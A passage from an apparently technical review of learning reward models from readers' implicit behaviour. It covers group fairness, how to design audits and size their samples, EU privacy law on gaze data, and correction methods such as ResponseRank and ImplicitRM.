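Chang and colleagues expect implicit feedback to create a "positive feedback loop", in which better answers attract more users, whose behaviour then improves the answers further. The opposite could happen for readers the chatbot serves badly. Some would leave, the system would record less behaviour from readers like them, and those readers would have even less weight in the next reward model.

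Suppose that B loses 10% of its members after each round of training and A loses none. After five rounds, B's share of readers falls from 50% to 37%, and the share of records favouring answer 1 rises from 63% to 69%. The developer might not notice, because the average satisfaction of the remaining readers would rise as dissatisfied ones left.

This last step is speculation. Han and colleagues found that people who sent more hearts were more likely to stay, but that doesn't show that poorly served readers leave, or that those readers belong to particular groups. They may keep using a chatbot because they have no better option. They may also ask it for plainer wording or complain, which gives the developer a clear signal.

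### Is explicit feedback fairer?

Explicit feedback also gives some people more weight than others. If 3% of A's members rate answers and only 1% of B's do, A supplies three quarters of the ratings. With β = 1 for both groups, 62% of the ratings favour answer 1, and A's preference prevails once A exceeds 25% of readers, almost the same figures as in the example with sharper signals. Only the ratio between the groups' rating rates matters, so a low overall rate does not itself cause a skew. But when rates are low, a small difference between them can produce a large ratio. If B's rate fell to 0.5%, A would supply six sevenths of the ratings.

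Ratings also vary in sharpness. Researchers introduced β for people who compare answers on purpose, and someone who struggles with the language of two answers may find it hard to judge which is better. *Reward Model Perspectives* found that reward models matched some demographic groups' opinions significantly better than others', although the match depended more on the model than on the group. The models also favoured the groups in a fairly similar order. Behavioural data would therefore be added to a system that is already unfair.

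Explicit feedback has two advantages over reading behaviour. A developer who pays annotators can recruit them from different groups and ask each to judge the same number of answers, which largely removes the effect of some people rating more often than others. Ratings are also much less likely to mean the opposite of what they appear to mean. People occasionally press the wrong button or send a heart to say goodbye, but few give a thumbs-up because an answer was hard to read.

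On the other hand, ratings are easier to manipulate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that under the Borda count, people may gain influence by misreporting their preferences, for instance by voting against a strong rival to their favourite. Misreporting preferences through eye movements would take much more effort.

The best argument for implicit feedback is that it includes people who never rate anything. If nobody in B gives ratings, an explicit dataset contains only A's preferences, and the reward model scores answer 1 higher however small A is. Even weak behavioural signals would give B some influence. With the β values of 2 and 0.5, B's preferred answer would score higher, but only once B made up more than about 76% of readers.

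This argument fails if B's signals are reversed. Suppose A has no preference between two other answers, and B prefers the second by one unit. If the system records nothing from B, the data are evenly split. If it records B's behaviour with a β of −0.5, 56% of the pooled records favour the first answer, so B would have been better off if the system had ignored that behaviour. Implicit feedback therefore helps people who don't rate answers only if the developer interprets their behaviour in the right direction, which is hardest to check for people who never give a rating.

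## Testing whether a reward model serves some readers worse

A developer can check how well a reward model interprets reading behaviour by also asking the readers which answers they prefer. Before running such a test, the developer has to decide what it would mean for the model to privilege some readers over others. At least three standards seem reasonable:

- Equal accuracy means that the model predicts each group's own stated preferences equally well.
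- Equal influence means that one reader's preferences change the learned ranking as much as another's.
- Equal satisfaction means that each group is equally happy with the chatbot that the model helps to train.

These standards can conflict. Suppose 70 first-language (L1) readers all prefer formal answers and 30 second-language (L2) readers all prefer plain ones. Each reader supplies the same number of records, and every record matches that reader's preference.

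| Method | Accuracy for L1 / L2 readers | Influence of one L2 reader relative to one L1 reader | Answers in the preferred style for L1 / L2 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for everyone, with equal weight per reader | 100% / 0% | 1 | 100% / 0% |
| One score for everyone, with extra weight for L2 readers | 50% / 50% | 2.3 | 50% / 50% |
| A separate score for each group, with one chatbot that follows the majority | 100% / 100% | 1 | 100% / 0% |

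Giving every reader equal weight meets only the standard of equal influence. Giving L2 readers extra weight can make the two styles tie, which equalises accuracy and satisfaction but leaves the model's predictions no better than chance. Separate scores predict everyone perfectly, but L2 readers still never get a plain answer. A chatbot that wrote in each reader's preferred style would meet all three standards, but it would need information about who was reading.

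Of accuracy, influence and satisfaction, accuracy is the easiest to measure because it needs only a set of choices that the model has not seen. To measure influence, a developer could remove equal numbers of readers from each group, retrain the model and compare how far the scores move. To measure satisfaction, the developer would have to train a chatbot and ask each group to judge it. An accuracy test can't replace this. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, the reward model with the best accuracy did not produce the best chatbots.

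### Should reading behaviour count as a preference?

Using stated preferences as the reference assumes that a deliberately stated preference is better evidence of what someone wants than their behaviour is. Many economists would dispute that. The revealed preference approach, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, infers what people want from what they choose and gives less weight to what they say. For example, someone might praise a long, scholarly answer to seem thoughtful and then copy the short one.

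Explicit ratings can also be unstable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which they rated how harmful prompts were. Both use a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the same person's scores for two nearly identical items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, 17% of paired ratings of equivalent prompts were more than 30 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that some people have no opinion and answer anyway, while others form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

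Revealed preference is a theory about choices, and most eye movements aren't choices. People also look closely at things they dislike, such as a mistake or an alarming claim, so a chatbot trained to hold their gaze could learn to alarm them. Copying an answer or closing the page fits the theory better because people do it on purpose.

Considered judgement reflects what a reader would stand by after reading both answers. The reader knows they are giving it and can explain it or take it back. But it favours people who find it easy to compare texts in the language of the chat, and it takes effort that most users will not make.

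Explicit choices are a better reference than reading behaviour for testing a reward model. If a test defined preference as reading behaviour, it could not detect when the model mistakes a learner's difficulty with a text for liking it. Explicit choices don't have to be perfect, as long as the test also measures how reliable they are.

### Designing an audit

An audit would record how people from each group read pairs of answers and then ask which answer they prefer and how strongly. Both groups should read pairs drawn at random from the same pool, so that differences between texts don't look like differences between readers. The pool should contain easy and difficult answers of similar quality, so that the effect of difficulty can be separated from the effect of liking. It should also keep the pairs that people disagree about, because groups are most likely to differ on those. Zhang and colleagues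 point out that the original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement.

The developer then tests the reward model on readers left out of its training data. The developer can start by comparing accuracy by group, but a gap can appear simply because one group's choices are less consistent. Suppose the model identifies the true preference 70% of the time in both groups. If L1 readers' choices match their true preferences 90% of the time, the measured accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. If L2 readers' choices match 80% of the time, it is 62%. The gap of 4 percentage points comes entirely from the difference in how often readers' choices match their true preferences.

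Repeating some pairs would show how consistently readers judge them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. A reader who judges 20 pairs could judge one or two of them again in a later session. That is too few to measure one reader's consistency, but repeats from 100 readers would give a reasonable estimate for the group.

The audit should also compare calibration, or how closely the model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. A model could be 64% accurate for both groups while assigning its predictions an average probability of 64% for L1 readers and 80% for L2 readers. Its mistakes about L2 readers would do more damage in a method that gives confident predictions more weight, such as the version of DPO that Chang and colleagues used.

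Neither comparison shows why a model fails. For that, the developer can test whether the link between behaviour and choice differs by group, using a logistic regression model:

P(reader chooses answer 1) = σ(b × t + d × g × t)

Here t is how much longer the reader spent on answer 1 than on answer 2, in standard deviations, and g is 0 for L1 readers and 1 for L2 readers. The slope is b for L1 readers and b + d for L2 readers, so if d is zero, reading time relates to choice in the same way in both groups. If b is 0.8 and d is −1.2, the slope for L2 readers is −0.4. An L1 reader who spends one standard deviation longer on answer 1 then chooses it 69% of the time, while an L2 reader who does the same chooses it 40% of the time. If t follows a bell curve, a system that counted longer reading as approval would correctly predict about 64% of L1 readers' choices and 42% of L2 readers'.

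This is a simple form of what psychologists call differential item functioning analysis, which checks whether people with the same underlying attitude respond differently because of their group. Ghafouri and colleagues stress that consistency checks cannot detect such differences. A reader who always lingers on difficult answers would pass a consistency check, but a model that treats lingering as approval would keep misjudging what that reader approves of.

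Some audits compare a model with a group's average judgement instead of with individual choices. These audits need the same number of annotators per item in each group, because unequal numbers can distort the measured gaps between groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested language models that predict how different groups would rate a text. Some groups had five ratings of an item, spread over several points of the scale, while others had only one, which a prediction either matched or missed. When the researchers kept a single random rating per group and item, most of the gaps between groups shrank substantially for models without instruction training, and a few changed direction. The gaps also shrank for instruction-trained models, but the gap by race kept its direction in every model.

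### How many readers an audit needs

Suppose the true accuracy is 64% for one group and 58% for another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the audit needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.64 × 0.36 + 0.58 × 0.42) / (0.64 − 0.58)² ≈ 1,030

comparisons in each group. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance.

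This assumes that every comparison comes from a different person. Comparisons from the same reader partly overlap in information because a model that is wrong about a reader once is more likely to be wrong about them again. If each reader gives m comparisons and the model's successes on the same reader have a correlation of 0.05, the required number of comparisons is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × 0.05. With 20 comparisons per reader the factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 2,000 comparisons from 100 readers.

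| Comparisons per reader | Readers needed per group | Comparisons needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,030 | 1,030 |
| 5 | 250 | 1,240 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 62 | 6,150 |

If the correlation between one reader's comparisons is 0.05, they are never worth more than 20 independent ones (1/0.05), however many the reader gives. An audit of this gap therefore needs at least 52 readers in each group. OASST-ETC (24 readers in total), GREAT (38) and IFLLM (59) are all too small. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. If it were 0.1, an audit with 20 comparisons per reader would need about 3,000 comparisons per group.

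IFLLM has 695 pairs. If two groups of readers had each supplied half of them, the reward model's accuracy would have to differ between the groups by about 10 percentage points for a test to detect the gap reliably, even ignoring the overlap between pairs from the same reader. If 10% of the pairs came from readers with dyslexia, the gap would have to be about 17 points. IFLLM's best reward model beats guessing by only 14 points, so finding no significant difference in such data would be very weak evidence that the model serves both groups equally well.

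A reversed signal would be much easier to find than a modest gap in accuracy. In the example where the slope is 0.8 for one group and −0.4 for the other, about 55 independent comparisons per group would be enough to detect the reversal. A developer with a small dataset could look for strong reversals first.

Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent comparisons between groups and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 40%. Lowering the level to 0.5% reduces that chance to about 5%, but each comparison then needs about 70% more data. It is better to choose a few groups in advance, based on what reading research predicts.

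### What audits of explicit data have found

Published audits of reward models concern dialect, demographic labels and opinions, but none uses reading behaviour. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire and colleagues rewrote 1,843 examples from the RewardBench test in African American Language (AAL), using rules that AAL speakers had helped to check. All 17 reward models they tested were less accurate on the AAL versions, and for 12 the drop was statistically significant. When someone asked for their partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly preferred a refusal in mainstream English, but preferred an answer that gave the number when the text was in AAL.

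Mire and colleagues kept the original preference labels, so the experiment shows whether a model recognises the same preference in another dialect, not whether it predicts what AAL speakers prefer. The translation may also have caused some of the bias. All 17 models scored the mainstream versions of answers above the rule-based AAL versions, but on human-written texts, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL, and two showed no significant difference. That comparison is also imperfect, because the human-written texts were mostly social media posts with no question attached.

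A later audit suggests that the bias is real but that its direction depends on the type of problem. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models the same answers to reasoning problems written in AAL or in standard American English. Eight of them scored the two versions differently by a statistically significant amount. Average scores across the models were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for AAL on logic and planning problems, though all the effects were small. Correcting for a uniform penalty on AAL would therefore make some of these errors worse.

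Score differences between groups don't always affect training. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test in which a reward model scored identical answers to prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. The model gave higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white or male person, by a constant of about 0.24. A common training method, GRPO, compares only answers to the same prompt, so a constant bonus cancels out. However, the model also preferred answers tailored to the person in the prompt, which does affect training because it changes which answer scores higher.

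The same caution applies to the gaps in average score that *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* reports between demographic groups. The study's most accurate reward models had smaller gaps than the others.

*Reward Model Perspectives*, an earlier paper by Elle, comes closer to testing whose preferences a model has learned. The study gave seven reward models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, converted their scores for the options into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. When the groups were ranked by how closely they matched each model, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67. The models' rankings were similar for income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.8), but much less so for education groups (0.42) and ethnic groups (0.3). The models best matched people from the American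 South with less formal education.

That last result is a reason not to guess which groups a reward model favours, since one might expect well-educated annotators to produce a model that agrees with well-educated people. But the surveys asked about politics and social issues. A model may match a reader's politics well and still give its highest scores to answers that the reader finds too long or too hard to read.

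### Are some groups less consistent than others?

If one group's records follow its preferences less reliably, pooling them with other groups' records gives that group less influence. Ghafouri and colleagues tested something similar for explicit ratings. For each annotator in PluriHarms, they calculated the ratio of the variation in harm ratings within a theme to the variation in all of that person's ratings. A ratio of 1 means the ratings varied as much within the theme as they did overall, which suggests that the person has a weak attitude toward the theme or none.

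Ghafouri and colleagues then tried to predict this ratio for 97 annotators from gender, race, age, education, income, politics, religion, use of social media and several psychological measures. None of the effects was statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimated difference for Black annotators, for instance, was 0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.08. The results for PRISM were similar. They conclude that developers can't screen out inconsistent annotators by their traits, though small effects remain possible.

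The data rule out the possibility that less educated or older annotators give much noisier ratings than others, which weakens the case that reward models disadvantage some reader groups. Developers who rely on explicit feedback therefore have less reason to worry that a standard demographic group loses influence because its ratings are inconsistent.

The result doesn't settle the question for reading behaviour because the predictors for PluriHarms did not include first language, dyslexia, ADHD or hearing. Education and age are poor substitutes, since a professor may have dyslexia or be reading in a third language. PRISM does record English proficiency, so it would be a good place to test whether L1 and L2 readers differ in how consistently they rate answers.

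More importantly, the study measured ratings, not behaviour. Someone can rate answers very consistently even if their reading times vary erratically or a badly calibrated webcam records their gaze poorly. A reader whose signal is reversed would also pass any consistency test.

Small differences between readers can also matter in aggregate. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) found that demographic information did little to improve predictions of how one person would rate a text's offensiveness, but helped more with predictions for groups and whole populations. Individual variation makes a small systematic difference hard to detect in one person's ratings, but the difference becomes clear when averaging over many people, as a reward model trained on millions of records does.

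Filtering by consistency can also favour some opinions over others, even if it affects all groups equally. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent annotators can hold different opinions from the rest, so a developer who discards their ratings as noise may lose those opinions as well.

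### What gaze reveals about the reader

To audit a reward model by group, a developer needs to know which group each reader belongs to, but few chatbot users have told the developer whether they have dyslexia or what their first language is. Software could try to infer this from how they read. Researchers already treat such inference as a standard task, and *Eye-tracking-while-reading* describes EyeBench, a benchmark for it.

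Language proficiency is fairly easy to estimate. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* scores second-language readers by how closely their eye movements resemble those of the average native reader. Among about 1,000 readers in one dataset, the best version of this score had a correlation of 0.54 with a vocabulary test. Reading speed alone reached 0.48, so the reading times a website records can predict proficiency nearly as well as eye-tracking data. But a correlation of about 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained, so the estimate is much better for comparing large groups than for classifying one person. Other researchers have inferred people's first language from how they read English.

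Detecting dyslexia appears to work better, at least on small samples. Huber, Reich and Jäger (2026), in *Fixation Sequences as Time Series*, used recordings of 53 readers of Danish, 18 of whom had dyslexia. They treated the eye's position over time as a curve, described its shape, including when it doubled back, and combined this with ordinary eye measures. The chance that the software gave a random reader with dyslexia a higher score than a random reader without it was 0.99 when everyone was a native speaker and 0.92 when the data included L2 readers. The drop makes sense because L2 readers and readers with dyslexia both tend to read slowly and skip fewer words.

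Results vary widely between studies. *INSIGHT* cites an accuracy of 80% in 97 readers aged 11 to 54, and of 96% in 185 children aged 9 and 10. *Distinguishing Dyslexia, Attention Deficit, and Learning Disorders* cites an earlier result of up to 81% in adolescents. Dutta, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled eye-movement and emerging multimodal frameworks for precision dyslexia screening*, reviewed 23 studies and found that most reported accuracies were between 80% and 95%. They warn that many of the studies were small, tested their software only on data from the same source, or used a reading score instead of a diagnosis. Software can also appear more accurate than it is when its training and test data both include recordings of the same person.

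Even an accurate dyslexia detector is a poor basis for an audit. Suppose it flags 90% of people with dyslexia and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, 100 of whom have dyslexia, it flags 90 people with dyslexia and 90 without. If the reward model is 58% accurate for readers with dyslexia and 64% accurate for others, its accuracy for the flagged group is 61%. The audit therefore measures a gap of about 3 percentage points instead of 6, and needs about four times as much data to detect it.

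That calculation assumes that the model works normally for the people the detector flags by mistake. Many of them may be slow readers whose behaviour the model misinterprets in the same way, in which case the gap would shrink less. But the audit would then be measuring the effects of slow reading, which a developer can study without labelling anyone as dyslexic.

### Privacy law and consent

In the European Union, inferring such traits raises legal questions under two main laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to some kinds of data, including health data, which companies may process only under listed exceptions such as explicit consent or certain scientific research. The regulation's introductory text counts information about a disability as health data, so a record that someone has dyslexia very probably qualifies. First language is not specially protected,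 but it can suggest ethnic origin, which is.

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the protection also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. In that case, publishing the name of someone's partner could disclose their sexual orientation. On a broad reading of the ruling, gaze recordings count as health data whenever someone could use them to detect dyslexia, while on a narrower reading they count only once a developer makes that inference. A careful developer would ask for explicit consent either way. Accepting a chatbot's general terms of use isn't explicit consent, and people must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

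The EU's AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes data about a person's behaviour. Its introductory text lists satisfaction as an emotion, so a reward model that estimates satisfaction from gaze could count as emotion recognition. The case is less clear for a model that only predicts which of two answers someone will choose. Since February 2025 the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban could affect a coding assistant that tracks employees' eyes, and perhaps paid annotation.

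The Act separately bans using biometric data to sort people into categories that infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. This list doesn't include dyslexia or first language. However, the Act classes systems that infer "sensitive or protected" characteristics from biometric data as high-risk, and disability is plausibly such a characteristic. Emotion recognition is also high-risk where it isn't banned. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. The duty to tell people that such a system is analysing them is due to start in August 2026.

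The Act also lets providers of high-risk systems process specially protected data to find and correct bias if other data would not be adequate, provided that they restrict access and delete the data afterwards. Most chatbots aren't high-risk, so their developers cannot rely on this permission. The Commission's proposal would extend it to other AI systems. Systems built and used only for scientific research fall outside the Act, but the GDPR still applies to them.

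Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track mouse and eye movements without consent. Mouse tracking is the more immediate risk because a website can do it without a camera and most users would never notice.

### Finding readers without guessing their traits

A developer can ask users with dyslexia to identify themselves and take part in an audit. If 1% of them agreed, finding 100 volunteers would take 10,000 users with dyslexia, or 100,000 to 200,000 users altogether if 5% to 10% of users have dyslexia. Large chatbots have far more users than that. But the volunteers may not be typical, since people who are comfortable disclosing dyslexia may have had more support with reading, and many people with dyslexia don't know they have it.

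A paid panel gives the developer more control. The developer can recruit 100 people per group, explain exactly what the software records, and give everyone a short vocabulary test and a screening test for dyslexia. At three minutes each, 2,000 comparisons per group take 100 hours of reading, which costs little compared with training a language model. The main drawback is that people may read more carefully when paid than they would at home. A smaller group of volunteers using the chatbot normally could show how much this matters.

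The audit could group readers by measured reading speed instead of by diagnosis or first language, and compare the slowest quarter with the rest. This would include slow readers without a diagnosis. It would miss people with ADHD or autism who read at a typical speed but whose reading times vary more or who reread more often. Auditing those groups would still depend on people choosing to identify themselves.

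## Correcting the signal before a reward is learned

When an audit shows that a reward model misinterprets some readers, the developer can try to correct their recorded behaviour before training on it. Some faults are much easier to correct than others. If a person reads everything slowly, the developer only needs to compare each of their reading times with their others. If a person rarely copies answers, the developer has to estimate how often they copy the ones they like. If a person lingers on answers they dislike, the developer can detect this only from other evidence, such as ratings.

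### Comparing readers with themselves

A developer can remove a reader's baseline by taking either the difference or the ratio of that person's times on two answers. Ratios correct for slowness that grows with the length of the text, as in L2 reading or dyslexia, and differences correct for a fixed delay. Suppose a typical reader spends 30 seconds on one answer and 20 on another, a difference of 10 seconds and a ratio of 1.5. Someone who reads at half the speed spends 60 and 40 seconds, which doubles the difference but leaves the ratio at 1.5. Someone who loses a fixed 20 seconds on each answer, perhaps while adjusting a magnifier, spends 50 and 40 seconds, which leaves the difference at 10 but lowers the ratio to 1.25.

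Chang and colleagues gave their random forest each answer's share of the reader's total reviewing time, in addition to differences and ratios. They capped the ratios at 100 so that a brief glance at one answer could not produce an extremely large one.

Most chatbots show one answer at a time, so there is often no second answer for comparison. The developer can use the reader's history instead and compute a standardised score:

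z = (t − m) / s

The corrected score is (t − m)/s, where t is the reader's time per word on this answer, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that reader's earlier times per word. If a slow reader averages 0.45 seconds per word with a standard deviation of 0.15, an answer that takes 0.60 seconds per word gets a score of 1. If a fast reader averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.05, an answer that takes 0.30 gets the same score. The score corrects for differences in how much readers' times vary as well as differences in their average speed.

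But the standard deviation includes chance variation, so readers whose times vary a lot by chance lose influence. Both readers in the discussion of ADHD spent 10 seconds longer on answers they liked, but chance variation was 5 seconds for one and 20 seconds for the other. If each reads equal numbers of liked and disliked answers of the same length, their total standard deviations are about 7 and 21 seconds, so the 10-second difference is 1.4 standard deviations for the first reader and 0.5 for the second. Giving the more variable reader less weight makes sense if the developer wants accurate predictions, but not if the developer wants readers to have equal influence.

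Standardising also assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall, so it magnifies the small preferences of a person who finds nearly all answers equally good. Every correction needs some assumption of this kind. Echenique and colleagues cite a 1977 result by d'Aspremont and Gevers that averaging people's preferences requires their strengths to be comparable to some degree. Echenique and colleagues make them comparable by assuming that everyone requires the same amount of evidence before choosing, while standardising does so by giving everyone's scores the same spread.

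Neither ratios nor standardised scores remove the extra time that L2 readers spend on rare words. The developer could estimate how much rare words slow each reader and subtract that time. In the earlier example, a language learner liked answer A one point more than B but spent one second less on it because A was easier. Each point of difficulty added 3 seconds to this learner's reading time, and B was one point harder. Subtracting 3 seconds from B's time changes the gap from −1 to +2, which matches the learner's preference for A. The developer needs to base the estimate on many answers whose difficulty and quality vary independently. If a reader likes easy answers because they are easy, the correction could also remove part of that preference.

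### A separate baseline or a separate slope

Statisticians often handle differences between people with mixed-effects models, which estimate an average relationship and each person's departure from it. He and colleagues used them to relate eye measures in GREAT to text quality. Leaving out a similar term for the language model that wrote the text, their model for fixation time is

quality = β₀ + uᵢ + β × log(time)

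where i stands for the student and uᵢ, called a random intercept, is that student's own baseline. If a student takes 50% longer over every text, log(time) rises by the same amount each time, and uᵢ can absorb the change. It does so only partly, because the method pulls each uᵢ towards zero. Subtracting each student's average log(time) first would remove the baseline completely.

The slope β is the same for everyone, so the model assumes that extra time means the same thing for every student. A random slope drops that assumption:

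quality = β₀ + uᵢ + (β + vᵢ) × log(time)

Now each student has a slope of β + vᵢ. The model also estimates how widely the slopes vary, which indicates how many students have a reversed signal. The average slope for fixation time in GREAT was −0.52. If individual slopes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 15% of students would have a positive slope, and a reward model that used the average would misinterpret their fixation times. The developer could estimate this share without knowing anyone's first language or diagnosis.

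However, random slopes need far more data from each person. The average slope in GREAT has a standard error of about 0.15. An estimate from one of the 38 students would have a standard error roughly √38 times as large, or 0.9, which is bigger than the slope itself. Differences in slope between students could therefore be detected in GREAT only if they were very large.

Lack of data also helps to explain why Chang and colleagues gained nothing when they told their random forest which of the five most active workers was reading. Three other features of the design made a gain unlikely:

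- The forest already had ratios and shares of each reader's own time, so much of what identity could correct was gone.
- Knowing who is reading does not by itself favour the left or the right answer. It helps only in combination with another feature, such as time. A decision tree chooses its questions one at a time by how much each improves the prediction, so it tends to overlook a question that is useful only together with the next one.
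- The markers covered only five of the 59 workers.

The result therefore supports comparing people with themselves, but is only weak evidence that time means the same for everyone.

A worker's identity should matter more when workers score single answers, because some score more generously than others. But Chang and colleagues did not include identity in the model that predicted such scores.

### Ranking times within each reader

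*ResponseRank*, which treats quick choices as a sign of strong preferences, uses only the order of each person's response times. The method first divides the choices into strata, groups within which times should be comparable, such as all the choices by one annotator. Within each stratum it ranks the choices from fastest to slowest. The paper illustrates this with four choices:

| Preferred answer | Response time | Example score difference |
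|---|---|---|
| a₁ over b₁ | 1.2 seconds | 1.7 |
| a₂ over b₂ | 1.7 seconds | 1.0 |
| b₃ over a₃ | 1.7 seconds | 0.9 |
| b₄ over a₄ | 2.3 seconds | 0.5 |
| Anchor | none | 0 |

The last column shows how much higher the reward model might score the preferred answer than the other one. The anchor is an artificial entry with a fixed score of 0, ranked below every real choice. Training therefore pushes every score difference above zero, which means that the reward model scores the preferred answer higher.

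The Plackett–Luce model turns these numbers into a probability for the whole ranking. It fills the places from the top. Each entry's chance of taking the next place is e raised to its score difference, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all entries not yet placed. In the example, the chances for the first four places are 0.41, 0.35, 0.48 and 0.62, and multiplying them gives the ranking a probability of about 4.3%. If all the score differences were zero, every order of the five entries would have a probability of 0.8%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed rankings as probable as possible.

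The chance for the fourth place is e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The method is therefore the same as ordinary reward modelling when a stratum contains only one choice. The example is simplified, because two of its choices took 1.7 seconds and the method puts tied choices into separate rankings.

Now suppose a second annotator makes the same choices but takes twice as long, with times of 2.4, 3.4, 3.4 and 4.6 seconds. If each annotator's choices are ranked separately, the second annotator's are in the same order as the first's, so the slowness has no effect. If all the choices were ranked together, the slow annotator's strongest preference, at 2.4 seconds, would come below the fast annotator's weakest, at 2.3.

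The researchers tested this with simulated annotators. In each run, they divided 50 choices among five strata and gave each stratum a random multiplier to imitate differences in speed. The method needed 61 to 83% of the data to match a Bradley–Terry model trained on all of it. The table shows accuracy on new choices, averaged over 100 runs, for three ways of simulating choices and times.

| Method | No random variation | Random choices and times | Drift-diffusion model |
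|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, without times | 77.7% | 76.9% | 76.3% |
| Times ranked within strata | 82.1% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| All times ranked together | 73.3% | 71.0% | 69.9% |

Without strata, using response times lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points compared with ignoring them. The paper's main text says this version stayed slightly above the baseline, but its tables contradict that. When the researchers removed the differences in speed, strata made little difference to accuracy, so a developer who is unsure whether annotators differ loses little by using strata.

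The simulation also tested a method that assumed an exact formula for how response time depends on preference. It was 83.2% accurate when the formula was correct and everyone had the same speed, but its accuracy fell to 64.2% when speeds differed. A rough correction that uses only the order can therefore be much safer than a precise one that treats everyone alike.

These differences in speed were artificial, and the method did not help when applied to data from real people. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, ranking each response time only against the same worker's times on texts of similar length. On the RewardBench 2 test, the resulting model scored no better than one trained with random rankings (47.2% against 47.7%) and worse than Bradley–Terry (52.6%). A typical worker's response times had a correlation of 0.47 with text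 length but only −0.08 with how strongly the annotators agreed, which the researchers used as a stand-in for strength of preference.

One likely reason is that the recorded times included explaining the choice and answering other questions. The method can work with a better signal, since the score rose to 55.6% when the researchers ranked choices by agreement between annotators instead of by time. But when readers have different tastes, agreement doesn't distinguish a pair on which two groups firmly disagree from one that nobody cares much about.

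### Weighting rare actions

Inverse-propensity weighting can correct for a missing action, which comparing a reader's times cannot. It weights each copy by one divided by the probability of that copy. In the earlier example, 100 readers in group A produced 40 copies of answer 1, and 100 readers in group B produced 10 copies of answer 2, so the weights are 1/0.4 = 2.5 and 1/0.1 = 10. Both weighted totals are 100 (40 × 2.5 and 10 × 10), so the answers tie, as they should.

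Large weights also magnify random variation. If every reader decides independently, the number of copies would typically vary by about 5 for group A and 3 for group B. After weighting, the totals vary by about 12 and 30. Group B's preferences therefore count equally on average, but the estimate of them is much less certain. The method also cannot account for the preferences of someone who never copies, because zero copies multiplied by any weight is still zero.

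Finding the right weights is harder. The copying rate equals the propensity only if everyone likes the answer, as the example assumes. If only half of group B liked answer 2, a copying rate of 10% would mean that those who liked it copied it 20% of the time. The correct weight would then be 5, and using 10 would make the answer look twice as popular with the group as it was.

Wang and colleagues try to estimate preference and propensity together with a method called ImplicitRM. It treats a recorded copy as the product of two hidden facts, each equal to 1 or 0:

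copy = preference × action

One network estimates the probability that the user likes the answer, and another the probability that the user acts. Suppose these are 0.6 and 0.5. The method assumes that the two facts are independent once the question and answer are known, which gives four possible groups:

| User likes the answer | User acts | Recorded as a copy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.3 |
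| No | Yes | No | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.3 |
| No | No | No | 0.2 |

A copied answer counts as fully liked. An answer that nobody copied belongs to one of the other three groups, whose probabilities add up to 0.7, so the chance that the user liked it is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. In training it counts as 43% liked and 57% disliked. The average over copied and uncopied answers is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.43 = 0.6, the correct share of liked answers.

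Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. This condition is hard to meet because the data determine only the product of the two probabilities. A copying rate of 30% could come from probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, or 0.3 and 1. The objective also stays the same if the two networks swap roles, so it does not determine which one represents preference. The correct split has to come from something else, such as patterns in the text.

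The researchers simulated copies from three datasets with explicit labels for helpfulness, overall quality and severity of harm. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each method explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
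| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM without learned propensities | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Inverse-propensity weighting did poorly here partly because this version still treated uncopied answers as disliked. ImplicitRM's advantage was largest when copies were rare. On UltraFeedback, it beat the uncorrected method by about 0.65 when users copied 10% of the answers they liked and by about 0.10 when they copied 90%. Chatbots trained with ImplicitRM's reward models were also safer than those trained with the competing methods.

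ImplicitRM's estimate of propensity still depends only on the question and answer. A developer could add a term for the user:
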